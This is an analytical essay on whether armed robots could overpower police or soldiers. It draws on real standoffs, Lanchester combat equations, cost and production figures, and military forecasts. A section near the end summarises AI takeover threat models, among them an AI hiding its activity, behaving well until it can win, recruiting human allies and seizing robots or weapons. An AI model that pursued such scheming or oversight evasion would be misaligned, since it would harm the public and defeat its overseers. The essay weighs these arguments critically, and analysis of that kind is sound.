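In July 2016 a gunman killed five officers at the end of a protest in Dallas and took cover in a college building. Negotiators had been talking to him for hours when he started firing an assault rifle again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman* (2016). Officers sent a small remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot towards him carrying an explosive charge, then detonated the charge, killing him. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that investigators found 118 shell casings in the 44-foot (13-metre) hallway between him and the negotiators.

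*Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say* (Halcli and Frazee, 2016) reports that Peter Singer, a strategist at the New America Foundation, called this the first lethal use of a robot by police. Pete Blair, who runs a police training centre in Texas, stressed in the same article that "a robot is not an autonomous unit", because an operator was controlling it. The robot's main advantage was that the police could risk losing it, while no officer could have walked down that hallway safely. An attacker who used robots would have the same advantage over the police.

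In the Hyannis standoff of March 2024, a man with a rifle disabled a police robot. CapeCod.com's *Mass State Police robot dog “Roscoe” took bullets at Hyannis standoff* (2024) gives the state police account. A trooper steered a Spot quadruped through the two upper floors of the house and into the basement, where the man came out of a bedroom and knocked it over. The trooper used Spot's self-righting function to stand it up, then walked it up the stairs behind the man. He knocked it over again and shot it three times, which cut its communications link and left it inoperable. He also fired at a tracked robot outside and missed. Officers then put tear gas into the house, and he surrendered soon after.

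A man on a staircase knocked down a 34 kg Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and three bullets disabled it. A company spokesperson said nobody had shot a Spot before, according to CBS News' *Wounded Boston Dynamics robot may have saved "real dog" or officer* (2024). The robot was unarmed and its operator was using it to search, so an armed one might have done better.

A tougher robot did better that September in Lubbock, Texas, where a man wanted for a parole violation had locked himself in a hotel room and shot at officers. A police sniper had already hit him when the bomb squad sent in its robot. The man threw a sheet over the robot, but the operator shook it off and put tear gas into the room, according to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*. Several minutes later the man crawled out through the broken window, and the operator drove the robot on top of him. KFI AM 640's *Texas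 Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024) adds that he fired several shots at the robot, which "managed to dodge" them. More likely he aimed badly, since no operator can react to a bullet. This is the closest any of these robots came to overpowering somebody, but the man had already been shot and had been breathing tear gas.

In June 2026, deputies in Sacramento County used a drone to take a knife out of a barricaded man's hand. They had taped a magnet to the drone, and a deputy flew it to within inches of him, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026). A robot dog then cleared debris, and a real police dog caught him. Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* describes the man as apparently unconscious. A conscious person could have swatted the drone away or held on to the knife.

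A person steered the robot in all of these cases. Governing's *Police 'Robot Dogs' Raise Concerns as More Departments Adopt Them*, a reprinted Bloomberg article, explains that Spot can do many industrial inspections by itself but relies on its operator for decisions. The trooper from Hyannis says Spot's battery lasts about an hour and a half, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a drone. Police robots run out of power too, but officers outside can change the battery.

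### Commercial robots that alarmed or hurt people

In the Macau incident, in March 2026, a Unitree G1 stopped behind a 70-year-old woman who was looking at her phone, and she panicked when she noticed it. She went to hospital as a precaution, though the robot had not touched her. Zee News' *World's first 'robot arrest'* (2026) reports that the robot was partly autonomous and partly controlled by an operator, and that two officers led it away, one with a hand on its shoulder. Zee News says the police impounded the robot, but NDTV's *Robot "Arrested" In Macau For Frightening 70-Year-Old Woman* and Kalinga TV's *Humanoid robot escorted away by police in Macau* (2026) both say it went back to its operator. Nothing in these reports suggests that the robot resisted, so the video doesn't show how two officers would fare against a G1 that did.

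The Arizona robot was harder to move because nobody nearby was controlling it. On 15 June 2026 an autonomous DoorDash delivery robot drove into a police operation in Chandler and did not turn back when officers warned it to. *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the police had to contact the company, which sent a technician, and that the robot was taken away in a truck. DoorDash said that it had "stopped and waited safely". The robot probably had no means of recognising a police order. Contacting the company worked because it was willing to help, but the owner of an attacking robot would not be.

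Injuries seem to come mostly from people standing too close, and an officer who grabs a robot could be hurt even if it has no fighting program. Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If so, it was probably performing a routine with a child in reach, and somebody should have kept the child back. In a widely shared video from 2025, a Unitree H1 hanging from a stand thrashed its limbs hard enough to drag the stand along while two men backed away.

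### How police handle an armed person in a building

Police usually surround the building, move neighbours out of danger, try to talk to the person and call a tactical team. *'Time is your biggest tactic'* (Roebuck, 2026) describes a 16-hour siege in Bakersfield, California, with ten hostages and suspected explosives, during which the FBI flew in its Hostage Rescue Team. Most of these steps would also work against a robot, and some would work better than they do against a person.

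Containment should work well against a walking robot, because the models on sale are slower than a running officer and the police can block a street with vehicles. Evacuation matters at least as much as it does with a human gunman, since it also removes potential hostages. Vives reports in *Suspect in fatal shooting of Calif. deputy killed after being run over* that when a gunman in Porterville, California, fired on officers serving an eviction notice, the authorities cleared four blocks and three schools locked down.

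During a long wait, people get tired and hungry, and some change their minds. Waiting only drains a robot's battery, but that happens within hours. If there were hostages, waiting would be much less attractive because the police could not be sure the hostages would survive until the battery ran out.

A robot differs most from a person in negotiation. In July 2026 an armed man in Portland, Oregon, who had said he wanted the police to kill him, surrendered after long talks with a crisis negotiator, according to the City of Portland's *Burglary and Stalking Suspect Armed with Realistic Looking Rifle Arrested* (2026). Negotiators can use a person's fear, exhaustion and family ties to persuade them to surrender, but a robot has none of these. A robot running a language model could hold a conversation, but the police would have no reason to trust its answers. If a person is steering the robot,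 though, the police can negotiate with that person or arrest them.

Tear gas helped to end the standoffs in Hyannis and Lubbock, but a robot has no eyes or airways for it to irritate. A robot also doesn't feel the pain or have the muscle contractions that a stun weapon causes in a person.

But the police would not have to avoid destroying a robot. They wait out a siege largely to protect everyone involved, including the suspect, and the law restricts when they may kill. With no hostages inside, a commander facing a robot could order officers to shoot it on sight or send an armoured vehicle through the wall. Police already have the equipment for this. In August 2026 tactical officers repeatedly rammed the back of a house in Glendale, Arizona, where a man had shot at them, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Glendale suspect barricaded after shooting at police officers* (2026). The Porterville standoff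 ended when officers deliberately ran over and killed the gunman with an armoured vehicle, which would also destroy a humanoid that weighs less than most adults.

### A standoff hour by hour

Suppose a humanoid with a full battery is in a building when the first patrol car arrives and stays active from then on. The table compares runtimes of two and five hours with response times from real incidents. Those times were not all measured from the same starting point. In Dallas in March 2026, for example, officers found a wanted man in a parked car at 9:13 pm and the tactical team arrived shortly after 10, according to KERA News' *Man ID'd as Jasmine Crockett's former bodyguard shot, killed by police* (2026). The 24-minute figure comes from KTTZ (2021), a Texas radio station, and refers to a standoff in the small town of Levelland.

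| Time | Police response | Charge left, 2-hour robot | Charge left, 5-hour robot | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two patrol officers | 100% | 100% | Assumed start |
| 24 min | Fast tactical team arrives | 80% | 92% | Levelland, 2021 (KTTZ) |
| about 50 min | Slower tactical team arrives | 58% | 83% | Dallas, 2026 (KERA News) |
| nearly 2 h | Robot and tear gas end the standoff | Almost empty | just over 60% | Lubbock, 2024 (Counter-IED Report) |
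| 5 h | Cordon still in place | Empty | Empty | None |
| about 7 h 40 min | Armoured vehicle ends the standoff | Empty | Empty | Porterville (Vives) |
| 16 h | Siege ends, with an FBI team flown in | Empty | Empty | Bakersfield (Roebuck) |
| 17 h or more | First soldiers on the streets | Empty | Empty | Los Angeles riots, 1992 |

The time in the last row starts on the evening when California's governor called up the National Guard. The first soldiers reached the streets the following afternoon, even though fires were already burning in the city. By then, both robots would have been out of charge for at least 12 hours. Either robot would still have more than half its battery left when a tactical team arrived, so the limited battery life would help only those who could wait, not the first officers.

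Mains power would let a robot hold out for longer. The robot that runs for five hours on a charge would be out of action for only about a fifth of the time while it recharged, and on a cable it could guard one room for as long as the power stayed on. The police can have the electricity company cut the supply, but some houses have backup power. Ignoring charging losses, a 13 kWh home battery would run a robot that draws 460 W for about 28 hours, and a 60 kWh electric car would run it for more than five days. The robot would still have to plug itself in, and its motors and joints would have to keep working.

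Officers also could not tell a robot with an empty battery from one that had shut down nearly everything to save power. They face a similar problem with people. The Sacramento deputies thought the man in the garage might be playing dead or lying in wait, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. In Arvada, Colorado, a drone showed no signs of life in a man an officer had shot on a roof, but first responders still held back because they did not know what was happening inside. CBS News' *Barricade situation in northwest Denver metro area ends in fatal shooting* reports that they reached him around 11 am, four hours after the first call. If a robot was not moving, the police could shoot it from a distance or send in their own robot first.

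### Where officers would be in real danger

The first few minutes are dangerous because officers may not know what they are facing. They might mistake a humanoid for a person in a costume or a lost delivery machine and walk up to it. In Porterville, the detective who died was among those who answered a radio call for help, and by then everyone knew there was a gunman.

Forcing a door is dangerous even for specialist officers. In Chicago in July 2026, a man fired through a front door as a tactical team tried to break it down, and hit an officer in the lower abdomen (Kubzansky, Kenny and Charles, 2026, *Chicago SWAT officer wounded in standoff with barricaded suspect*). The officer was wearing a bullet-proof vest but still needed surgery. In Levelland, the tactical team arrived quickly, but the gunman killed its commander and wounded four other people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.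 The police caught him at about 11:30 pm, after sending in robots and gas.

These gunmen were ordinary people with firearms, so an armed robot would not need superhuman abilities to kill the first officers through a door. A robot lying in wait would also avoid many of its weaknesses, since it would not have to climb stairs, work a door handle or keep its balance in a struggle. It would still have to recognise a target and fire accurately, and little public evidence shows how well a humanoid can do either. A robot that fires at anything that moves needs less judgement, but it may give away its position or waste its ammunition on a police drone.

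A robot that won this encounter would still be inside the building. Once officers know it is armed, they can pull back behind cover and watch the exits. They are in danger again if they have to go in, most obviously to rescue hostages or a wounded colleague, who could die while officers waited for the robot's battery to run out.

### What police have against drones

A drone can escape by flying over a police cordon, so officers have to find it and bring it down quickly. They can use their own drones to look for it. About 1,500 US police agencies have drone programmes, according to a Los Angeles police figure cited by Bindman. In a pilot scheme in Yucaipa, California, drones had answered more than 100 calls and reached 71% of them before deputies did. These drones mainly give officers a view of the scene, and they can be shot down. Porterville's sheriff said the gunman there shot down a police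 drone with his rifle. Officers could also shoot at an attacking drone, but a small, fast target is hard to hit and the bullets would land somewhere in the neighbourhood.

Until December 2025, US law reserved the power to jam or take over drones for a few federal agencies. Congress then extended it to state and local officers who complete federal training. Police associations had spent years lobbying for this, arguing that federal teams could protect only a small share of public events. Training and equipment will take time to spread, and a patrol officer is unlikely to have a jammer in the car. Jamming doesn't stop a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, like those used in Ukraine, or one that finds its target without a radio link.

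Many armed robots at once would be a bigger problem for the police than any single robot. A typical tactical team can handle only one serious siege at a time. The Bakersfield siege involved a single building and still needed outside specialists. If there were armed robots in ten buildings across a city, patrol officers would have to hold most of the cordons, at least until tactical teams arrived from elsewhere. The robots' batteries would run down just as quickly, but the police would have far fewer people at each building to rescue anyone trapped inside before then.

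## Models, arguments and forecasts of robots against armed forces

How much numbers matter in a fight depends on how the two sides meet. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how two forces wear each other down, and military analysts still use versions of them. These equations give a first estimate of how good one robot would have to be to beat several people.

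### One robot against several people

Suppose R robots fight P people, and everyone can shoot at everyone on the other side. Each robot puts r people out of action per minute, and each person puts p robots out of action per minute. Then

people lost per minute = r × R

robots lost per minute = p × P

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other, which removes time, and finds a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

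r × R² − p × P² = constant

The robots win if this quantity is positive at the start, because they can't be the side reduced to zero, and the people win if it is negative. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which analysts call the square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

To match four officers, one robot would have to be 16 times as effective as each of them (4²), and to match a squad of nine soldiers, 81 times. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that winning takes more than the square, because at exactly the square both sides wear each other down to nothing.

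A robot would reach an advantage of 16 by disabling people four times as fast as an officer could and taking four times as long to disable, because the two factors multiply. Against the squad, both factors would have to be nine. A steady gun mount might provide part of the first factor and armour part of the second, but no humanoid on sale has publicly demonstrated either advantage in a fight.

The square law treats losses as a smooth flow, although one robot is either working or not. MacKay recommends a step-by-step version for small numbers, and luck also matters more when few are fighting. In a simple version with chance, each side's next disabling hit comes at a random moment, at a steady average rate. If A is the robot's advantage over each person, then

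chance of beating N people = A/(A+1) × A/(A+2) × … × A/(A+N)

| Robot's advantage over each person | Against 2 | Against 4 | Against 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 17% | 0.8% | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 4 times | 53% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 16 times | 84% | 56% | 9% |
| 81 times | 96% | 89% | 59% |

A robot that fights only as well as one officer would beat two officers about one time in six. Surprise would improve its odds because the officers would not shoot back at first. But even a robot with an advantage of 81 would lose to the squad about two times in five.

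### When numbers count for less

In some fights a large force can't use all its members at once. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) associates a different rule, the linear law, with one-on-one fights in sequence. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives the formula, which in the letters used here is

r × R − p × P = constant

Under this law, one robot needs an advantage of only 4 against four officers and 9 against nine soldiers. A corridor so narrow that only the person in front can shoot would nearly meet these conditions.

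Splitting a force has a similar effect. In MacKay's example, one army has twice as many soldiers as its opponent, but the opponent's soldiers are three times as effective. The larger army wins if all its soldiers fight together. If it fights as two equal halves, one after the other, the smaller army wins with nearly 60% of its soldiers left. By the same arithmetic, a robot that met the squad in three separate groups of three would need an advantage of 27 instead of 81. Police have some control over this, because officers who stay outside can all watch the same exit, while officers who go in may have to enter in small groups.

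A hidden robot would also do better than the square law predicts. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes an ambush model by the analyst Seymour Deitchman, in which one side can aim while the other can only fire into the area where it thinks the enemy is. If a robot filled a twentieth of that area, each soldier's fire would be about a twentieth as effective, and the advantage the robot needed against nine soldiers would fall from 81 to about four. The robot would lose most of this benefit once spotted.

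An information advantage can last much longer in a city. In *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011), losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of attackers, so even a large force struggles to suppress a small one spread through a population. A single humanoid walking down a street could not hide this way, but a hostile delivery robot might be able to if it were among thousands of identical harmless ones.

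The square law can also fail to describe the early stages of a fight between a small, technologically superior force and a larger one. MacKay considers a case where the small force has more targets than it can shoot at, while the larger force can't use all its fighters at once. The linear law then describes the early stages better. But the small force's advantage fades as the larger force shrinks, and MacKay warns that the small force may still lose.

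None of these formulas predicts real battles well. MacKay reports that attempts to fit them to the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes have had only partial success, and different battles give very different exponents. One analysis of many battles suggests an exponent of about 0.7 instead of 2. With that exponent, a robot would need an advantage of less than 3 against four people and less than 5 against nine, compared with 81 against nine under an exponent of 2. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula, though the data come from human armies and are weak evidence about a single machine.

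*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes Lanchester's model as a fight between two isolated sides without reinforcements. That suits a lone robot but not the police, who would call for more officers as soon as the shooting started. The model also leaves out retreat. In practice, officers who were losing would pull back to a cordon, and the robot would later have to beat a larger force with less charge in its battery.

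### What each side pays

A force can win every fight and still lose a war if its losses cost too much. Analysts often compare the cost of a weapon with the cost of what it destroys. If a drone costs *d* dollars and has a chance *q* of disabling its target, the average cost of disabling one target is *d*/*q*.

The table assumes that one in ten FPV drones disables a robot and that each drone costs $500, as a simple model without expensive guidance might. If each cost $1,000, the values in the last column would halve. *How Much Does a Phantom MK-2 Humanoid Robot Cost?* (Pow, 2026) gives $300,000 as the price Foundation reportedly charges defence customers, but this cost guide is a weak source.

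| Robot | Price | Drones for the same money | Robot's price divided by cost of disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom, reported defence price | $300,000 | 600 | 60 |
| Phantom MK-1, reported price | $150,000 | 300 | 30 |
| Foundation's long-term cost target | $20,000 | 40 | 4 |
| Unitree G1, base model | $13,500 | 27 | 2.7 |

A defender could use 300 drones at $500 each to disable one $150,000 humanoid and break even on equipment. This calculation excludes the crews' time and any damage the robot did before it was hit. Ukrainian units avoid driving ground robots in daylight because of the threat from these drones, according to Small Wars Journal (2025).

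A Javelin anti-tank missile costs roughly $200,000, so an army that fires one at a $15,000 ground robot loses more money than its opponent even if the missile hits. Soldiers cost even more, because a state has to recruit, train and equip them and support the families of those who die. An attacker unconcerned about its robots could accept losses that no government would accept among its soldiers.

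Under the square law, halving the price of a robot doubles the number a budget buys and quadruples their combined strength. For $1.5 million, a force could buy ten Phantoms or a hundred $15,000 tracked robots. To match a platoon of 30 soldiers, each Phantom would have to be nine times as effective as a soldier, while each tracked robot would have to be only 9% as effective.

However, at the three people per machine that Khartiia used in December 2024, the hundred robots would need 300 people, ten times the size of the platoon. The equation also assumes that both sides can hit each other. When 28 Ukrainian robots reportedly failed near Lyman, Russian drone crews apparently stopped them while staying out of the robots' range. If so, a larger group would have given the crews more targets without putting them in more danger.

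Whether robot losses are worthwhile also depends on the mission. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a Ukrainian soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six ground robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre trip. At typical prices, the six lost robots cost between $60,000 and $180,000 in total. Judged only by the equipment lost, the mission went badly, but the alternative was to send people over the same ground.

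### Two military models

The most relevant Chinese study is an August 2025 paper from a test centre of the National University of Defense Technology in Xi'an. According to Reuters, it models six "combat robots" (humanoids, robot dogs or uncrewed vehicles) split between two assault teams. The robots work with ground troops to clear an enemy-held building floor by floor and room by room.

The researchers assumed equipment they expected to be available within five to ten years, so the result depends on robots that did not exist in 2025. The paper does not specify what weapons the robots carry, when they may fire, or how they deal with civilians. The last omission makes the task much easier, because telling a fighter from a resident is one of the hardest parts of clearing a building.

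The soldiers in the model matter as much as the robots. At the 81% success rate that Tang and colleagues measured on unfamiliar doors, a robot would get through ten doors in a row without retries only about 12% of the time. A soldier beside it could open any door it failed to open. The study therefore shows how Chinese military researchers imagine using robots, but it doesn't test whether robots could take a building without people.

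Ukraine's best-known estimate is that ground robots could cut losses by up to 30%. According to Defence Redefined, it comes from a simulation by the Central Research Institute of Ukraine's armed forces, which an unnamed General Staff source described to the Ukrainian news site NV. The source said, for example, that small remote-controlled carriers had taken over almost all supply deliveries within 5 km in the units that used them, so fewer soldiers had to cross dangerous ground.

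Some reports soon presented the estimate as a result. Charter 97's *The Ukrainian forces are using robotized military equipment at the front* (2024), dated 30 October, says in its text that losses fell by almost a third, but its subheading says "almost threefold", which would be more than twice as large a cut. A week later, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine presents four ground robotic systems for front line* (2024), the minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the General Staff was reporting that losses had already fallen. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* also presents the 30% cut as a reported result. 112.ua's *Let robots perish, not people* is more careful and says that robots *can* help reduce losses by that much. It attributes the General Staff's plans to Vitaliy Dobryansky, who heads the General Staff's innovation work.

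NV's source said fighting at the front had confirmed the simulation, but none of these accounts gives casualty counts for similar units with and without robots. Bidochko describes the 30% as an upper limit for units that use ground robots systematically. She adds that it applies to a war in which the front moves slowly, soldiers are scarce and supplies follow the same routes under constant drone surveillance. An army fighting abroad would have to bring its spare parts, repair teams and communications.

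Under the square law, cutting a force's loss rate by 30% helps it about as much as adding 20% more people. The comparison is rough because most of the lives are saved on supply routes, not in firefights. A state's own forces can also gain this benefit, and a robot force attacking a country in the 2030s would probably face soldiers with robots of their own.

### Would an AI need robot bodies?

People who doubt that an AI system could take over by force often point out that humans have the guns and control the electricity. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made an early version of this argument in Vox in 2014, writing that machines depend on people to power them, repair them and build their replacements. This was one of five reasons in his article, which Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises. The first was that real intelligence takes more than computing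 power.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined a more extreme question in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team looked for ways AI could cause human extinction and concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible. An AI system would need that goal, control of the necessary physical systems, human help that it could keep hidden, and the ability to carry on without people. The last three would also matter in an attempt to defeat a state, though the attacker might need them for less time.

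*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to RAND from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. States do usually give up long before they run out of soldiers, but the example makes defeating one look too easy. German troops had already fought their way across much of the country and killed more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their cities. An AI system without a large force on the ground might be able to threaten a government, but enforcing a surrender would be harder.

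Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker, makes the fullest argument that an AI system would not need a body at first. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he assumes that somebody develops an AI system around 2036 that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, or it could run about 300 million copies for a year each.

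Karnofsky then suggests how such a population of AI systems might gain physical power. They could earn money, recruit human allies and acquire property where nobody would switch them off. They could also operate existing robots and weapons remotely, or get people to build more. He considers the objection that people could unplug them, and replies that the systems would behave well until they had a real chance of winning, or would hide what they were doing on a company's own servers. He accepts that if people noticed early enough, they could attack or shut down the few sites that held most of the servers, and he calls the details speculative.

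The first step, from one system to very many copies, is the easiest to accept because software is easy to copy. It is harder to say how much the copies could do. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's essay, doubts that anyone knows how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving in about a year, or that they would be useful in every part of the economy. Its author still finds a takeover plausible and thinks the argument doesn't depend on such large numbers.

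Robot bodies are much scarcer than copies of an AI system. If 25,000 to 50,000 humanoid robots exist, 300 million copies would have one robot for every 6,000 to 12,000 copies. People are far more numerous than robots, and an AI system could try to recruit them. Remote recruitment works on a small scale. Russian intelligence services have paid strangers in Europe over the messaging app Telegram to commit arson and sabotage, though police have caught many of them. Persuading thousands of people to fight their own government is much harder, and an AI system that could do it would need very few robots.

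Taking over existing weapons would be quicker than building new ones, but most of them need crews. Even the remotely controlled robots in Ukraine need people to load their guns and change their batteries. This dependence on crews provides less protection as weapons become easier to operate without people. Either side could exploit weaknesses in software, an attacker to gain control of machines and a defender to stop an attack.

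In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, RAND researchers Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) also warn that millions of civilian robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system. Vermeer expects extinction to be very hard to bring about, but takes large-scale attacks through hijacked robots seriously. These views are compatible because a country can suffer terrible damage without losing a war.

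The warning depends on what the robots can physically do. The paper's count includes self-driving cars and drones, which can cause harm by crashing, and household robots that can do very little. New software can't add arms to a robot vacuum cleaner or increase a humanoid's battery capacity. Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about future robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and onboard computing with AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They recommend making robots more specialised, which would limit what any one of them could do after a hostile update.

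### Robots by the million

Outnumbering a state's forces with robots would require mass production. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems directing a rapid build-up of robot factories with government approval. In the ending in which humanity loses, the AI uses disease rather than humanoid robots to defeat people, and the robots matter mainly because they keep the economy running afterwards. That role is closer to Vermeer's last requirement than to robots beating soldiers.

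How soon that many robots could exist depends mostly on how fast production grows. If makers built 30,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled output every year, the total built would pass two million, about the number of American soldiers and police combined, in 2032. If they quadrupled output every year, it would do so in 2029. Shipments more than quadrupled from 2024 to 2025, but from a very small base, and going from 2,500 robots to 15,000 is much easier than going from 500,000 to two million.

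These robots would also belong to thousands of owners and be spread around the world. Governments would have years to notice the factories and require ways to switch the robots off. Karnofsky would reply that people would build the robots anyway because they were profitable, and would trust them because they had behaved well. That is a serious argument about the 2030s, but it has little bearing on whether a robot could defeat police in 2026.

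An AI system assembling a fighting force would probably choose drones over humanoids, because drones are cheaper and already work in combat. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that swarms could coordinate far better than people. He compared this to a football match with 100 players a side and 50 balls, which people would struggle to organise but robots might play perfectly. He also described a possible tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control.

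Coordination of this kind would help robots concentrate their fire, which is an advantage under the square law. But the robots would need communication links that survive jamming, or enough onboard computing to coordinate without them. Bidochko reports that each additional drone in Ukraine still generally needs another operator. She cites an estimate by the head of the company Ark Robotics that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

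### What a robot force needs behind it

Every robot in the field depends on work that happens elsewhere, and people still do most of that work.

| Need | Who does the work now | How far machines could do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Power | People run the grid, deliver fuel and change batteries | Robots can dock at a charger, but the supply behind it needs maintenance |
| Repair | Technicians, often in workshops near the front | Software can help find faults, but skilled hand work is difficult |
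| Parts | Specialised suppliers in several countries | Many machines are automated, but people keep the supply chain working |
| Communications | Operators choose and repair links | Automatic switching between links is a current goal |
| Factories | Automated lines with human staff | No known factory can build and maintain a whole robot force without people |

Replacing losses is a large job even for simple machines. Bidochko reports that, according to Maksym Vasylchenko, head of the Ukrainian robot maker Tencore, one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day in late 2025, a rate of 730 to 1,825 a year. At this rate, 15,000 robots would cover a year's losses for 8 to 20 brigades, far fewer than Ukraine has. That brigade was probably a heavy user, so most would lose fewer, but a robot force would still shrink quickly without steady production.

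The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* predicts that the side that learns, trains and expands production faster will have the advantage. Access to parts could limit that expansion. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that Chinese robot makers still rely on Western and Japanese firms for some high-end components. China could learn to make these components itself, but a robot force that captured a single assembly plant would still need a supply of parts.

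Communicating with ground robots is getting harder as distances grow. Bidochko writes that many early Ukrainian ground robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, while supply routes through the most dangerous zone are now 15 to 20 km long. Since mid-2026 Russia has also used a dedicated system to jam the frequencies that Ukraine's Starlink terminals use. The ground robots can reach about 15 km/h, but real missions are often much slower. In March 2026 one took 12 hours to travel about 12 km each way near Pokrovsk to fetch a wounded soldier, an average of 2 km/h. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

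MacKay's model shows why support can be worth more than extra fighters. Suppose a force has N members, of whom P fight, and each fighter's effectiveness is proportional to the number of supporters per fighter, (N − P)/P. The force's strength under the square law is then proportional to

(N − P)/P × P² = (N − P) × P

which is greatest when half the force fights and half supports it. If support helps less than that, the best share of fighters rises. With the traditional ratio of one headquarters company to three fighting companies, for example, a 10% increase in support would make each fighter only about 5% more effective. Khartiia's operation was beyond either ratio, with about three people for every machine.

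An AI system could reduce the number of people needed for each robot by planning routes, ordering parts and supervising vehicles, even before robots could do the rest of this support work. But according to Bidochko, the Kyiv School of Economics Institute still lists loading and unloading among the tasks that developers should automate next. Depending on people to load its vehicles would be a weakness for a robot force without willing human allies, because those people could refuse, and police or soldiers could stop them.

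### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts of when humanoid soldiers will arrive range from about a year away to the mid-2030s. In September 2026 Malcolm Davis, a senior analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told Reuters that he did not yet see them as practical battlefield systems, but that they could well be "in five to ten years", or between 2031 and 2036. The Chinese researchers who modelled the building assault gave the same interval a year earlier, or 2030 to 2035. Vermeer and colleagues quote a 2024 judgement by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, that widespread use of humanoids within a decade looked increasingly feasible, though this was not specifically about combat.

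Robot makers give earlier dates. Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* reports that Foundation aims to build at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. That is more than twice as many humanoids as the whole industry shipped in 2025. Foundation's first two robots in Ukraine mostly did supply tasks, and the company has since paid its staff late. Meeting the production target would not show that the robots could fight.

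Several earlier target dates have already passed.

| Forecast or target | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China to establish a "world-class" humanoid industry | 2025 | Largely met in production, but some high-end parts still come from abroad |
| 15,000 ground robots for Ukraine's military | 2025 | Reportedly met |
| Thousands of Optimus robots in Tesla's factories | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Launch of Foundation's Phantom 2 | April 2026 | Months late |
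| At least 40,000 Foundation robots a year | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Humanoids practical in battle, Chinese researchers | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |
| Humanoids practical in battle, Davis | 2031 to 2036 | Not yet due |

The Chinese result is based partly on a BofA Global Research estimate, reported by Reuters, that Chinese makers accounted for about 95% of humanoid shipments in 2025. The Ukrainian target comes from Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025). Rivero later gave the same figure, 15,000, as the number delivered, so he may have been repeating the plan. If the deliveries happened, the record favours simple machines that an army is waiting to buy over humanoids that have yet to prove useful.

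Chinese military authors mostly give conditions for using humanoid robots in combat, not dates. In July 2025 an article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, argued that humanoids could move from supporting combat to "primary combat". It also discussed letting them fire on a living target after a person had verified the target. That November, Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that humanoids still had unsolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence. He expected them to "stream onto the battlefield" after technical breakthroughs, lower manufacturing costs and industrial-scale production.

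By late 2026, costs were falling and production was growing quickly, so there was at least some progress toward two of Wang's conditions. Progress on the technical breakthroughs is harder to judge. Movement has improved the most, as the races in Beijing showed, but robots still struggle with unfamiliar doors and with people who interfere. If those problems outlast the production problems, armies could have access to large numbers of cheap humanoids several years before the robots are much use in a fight.
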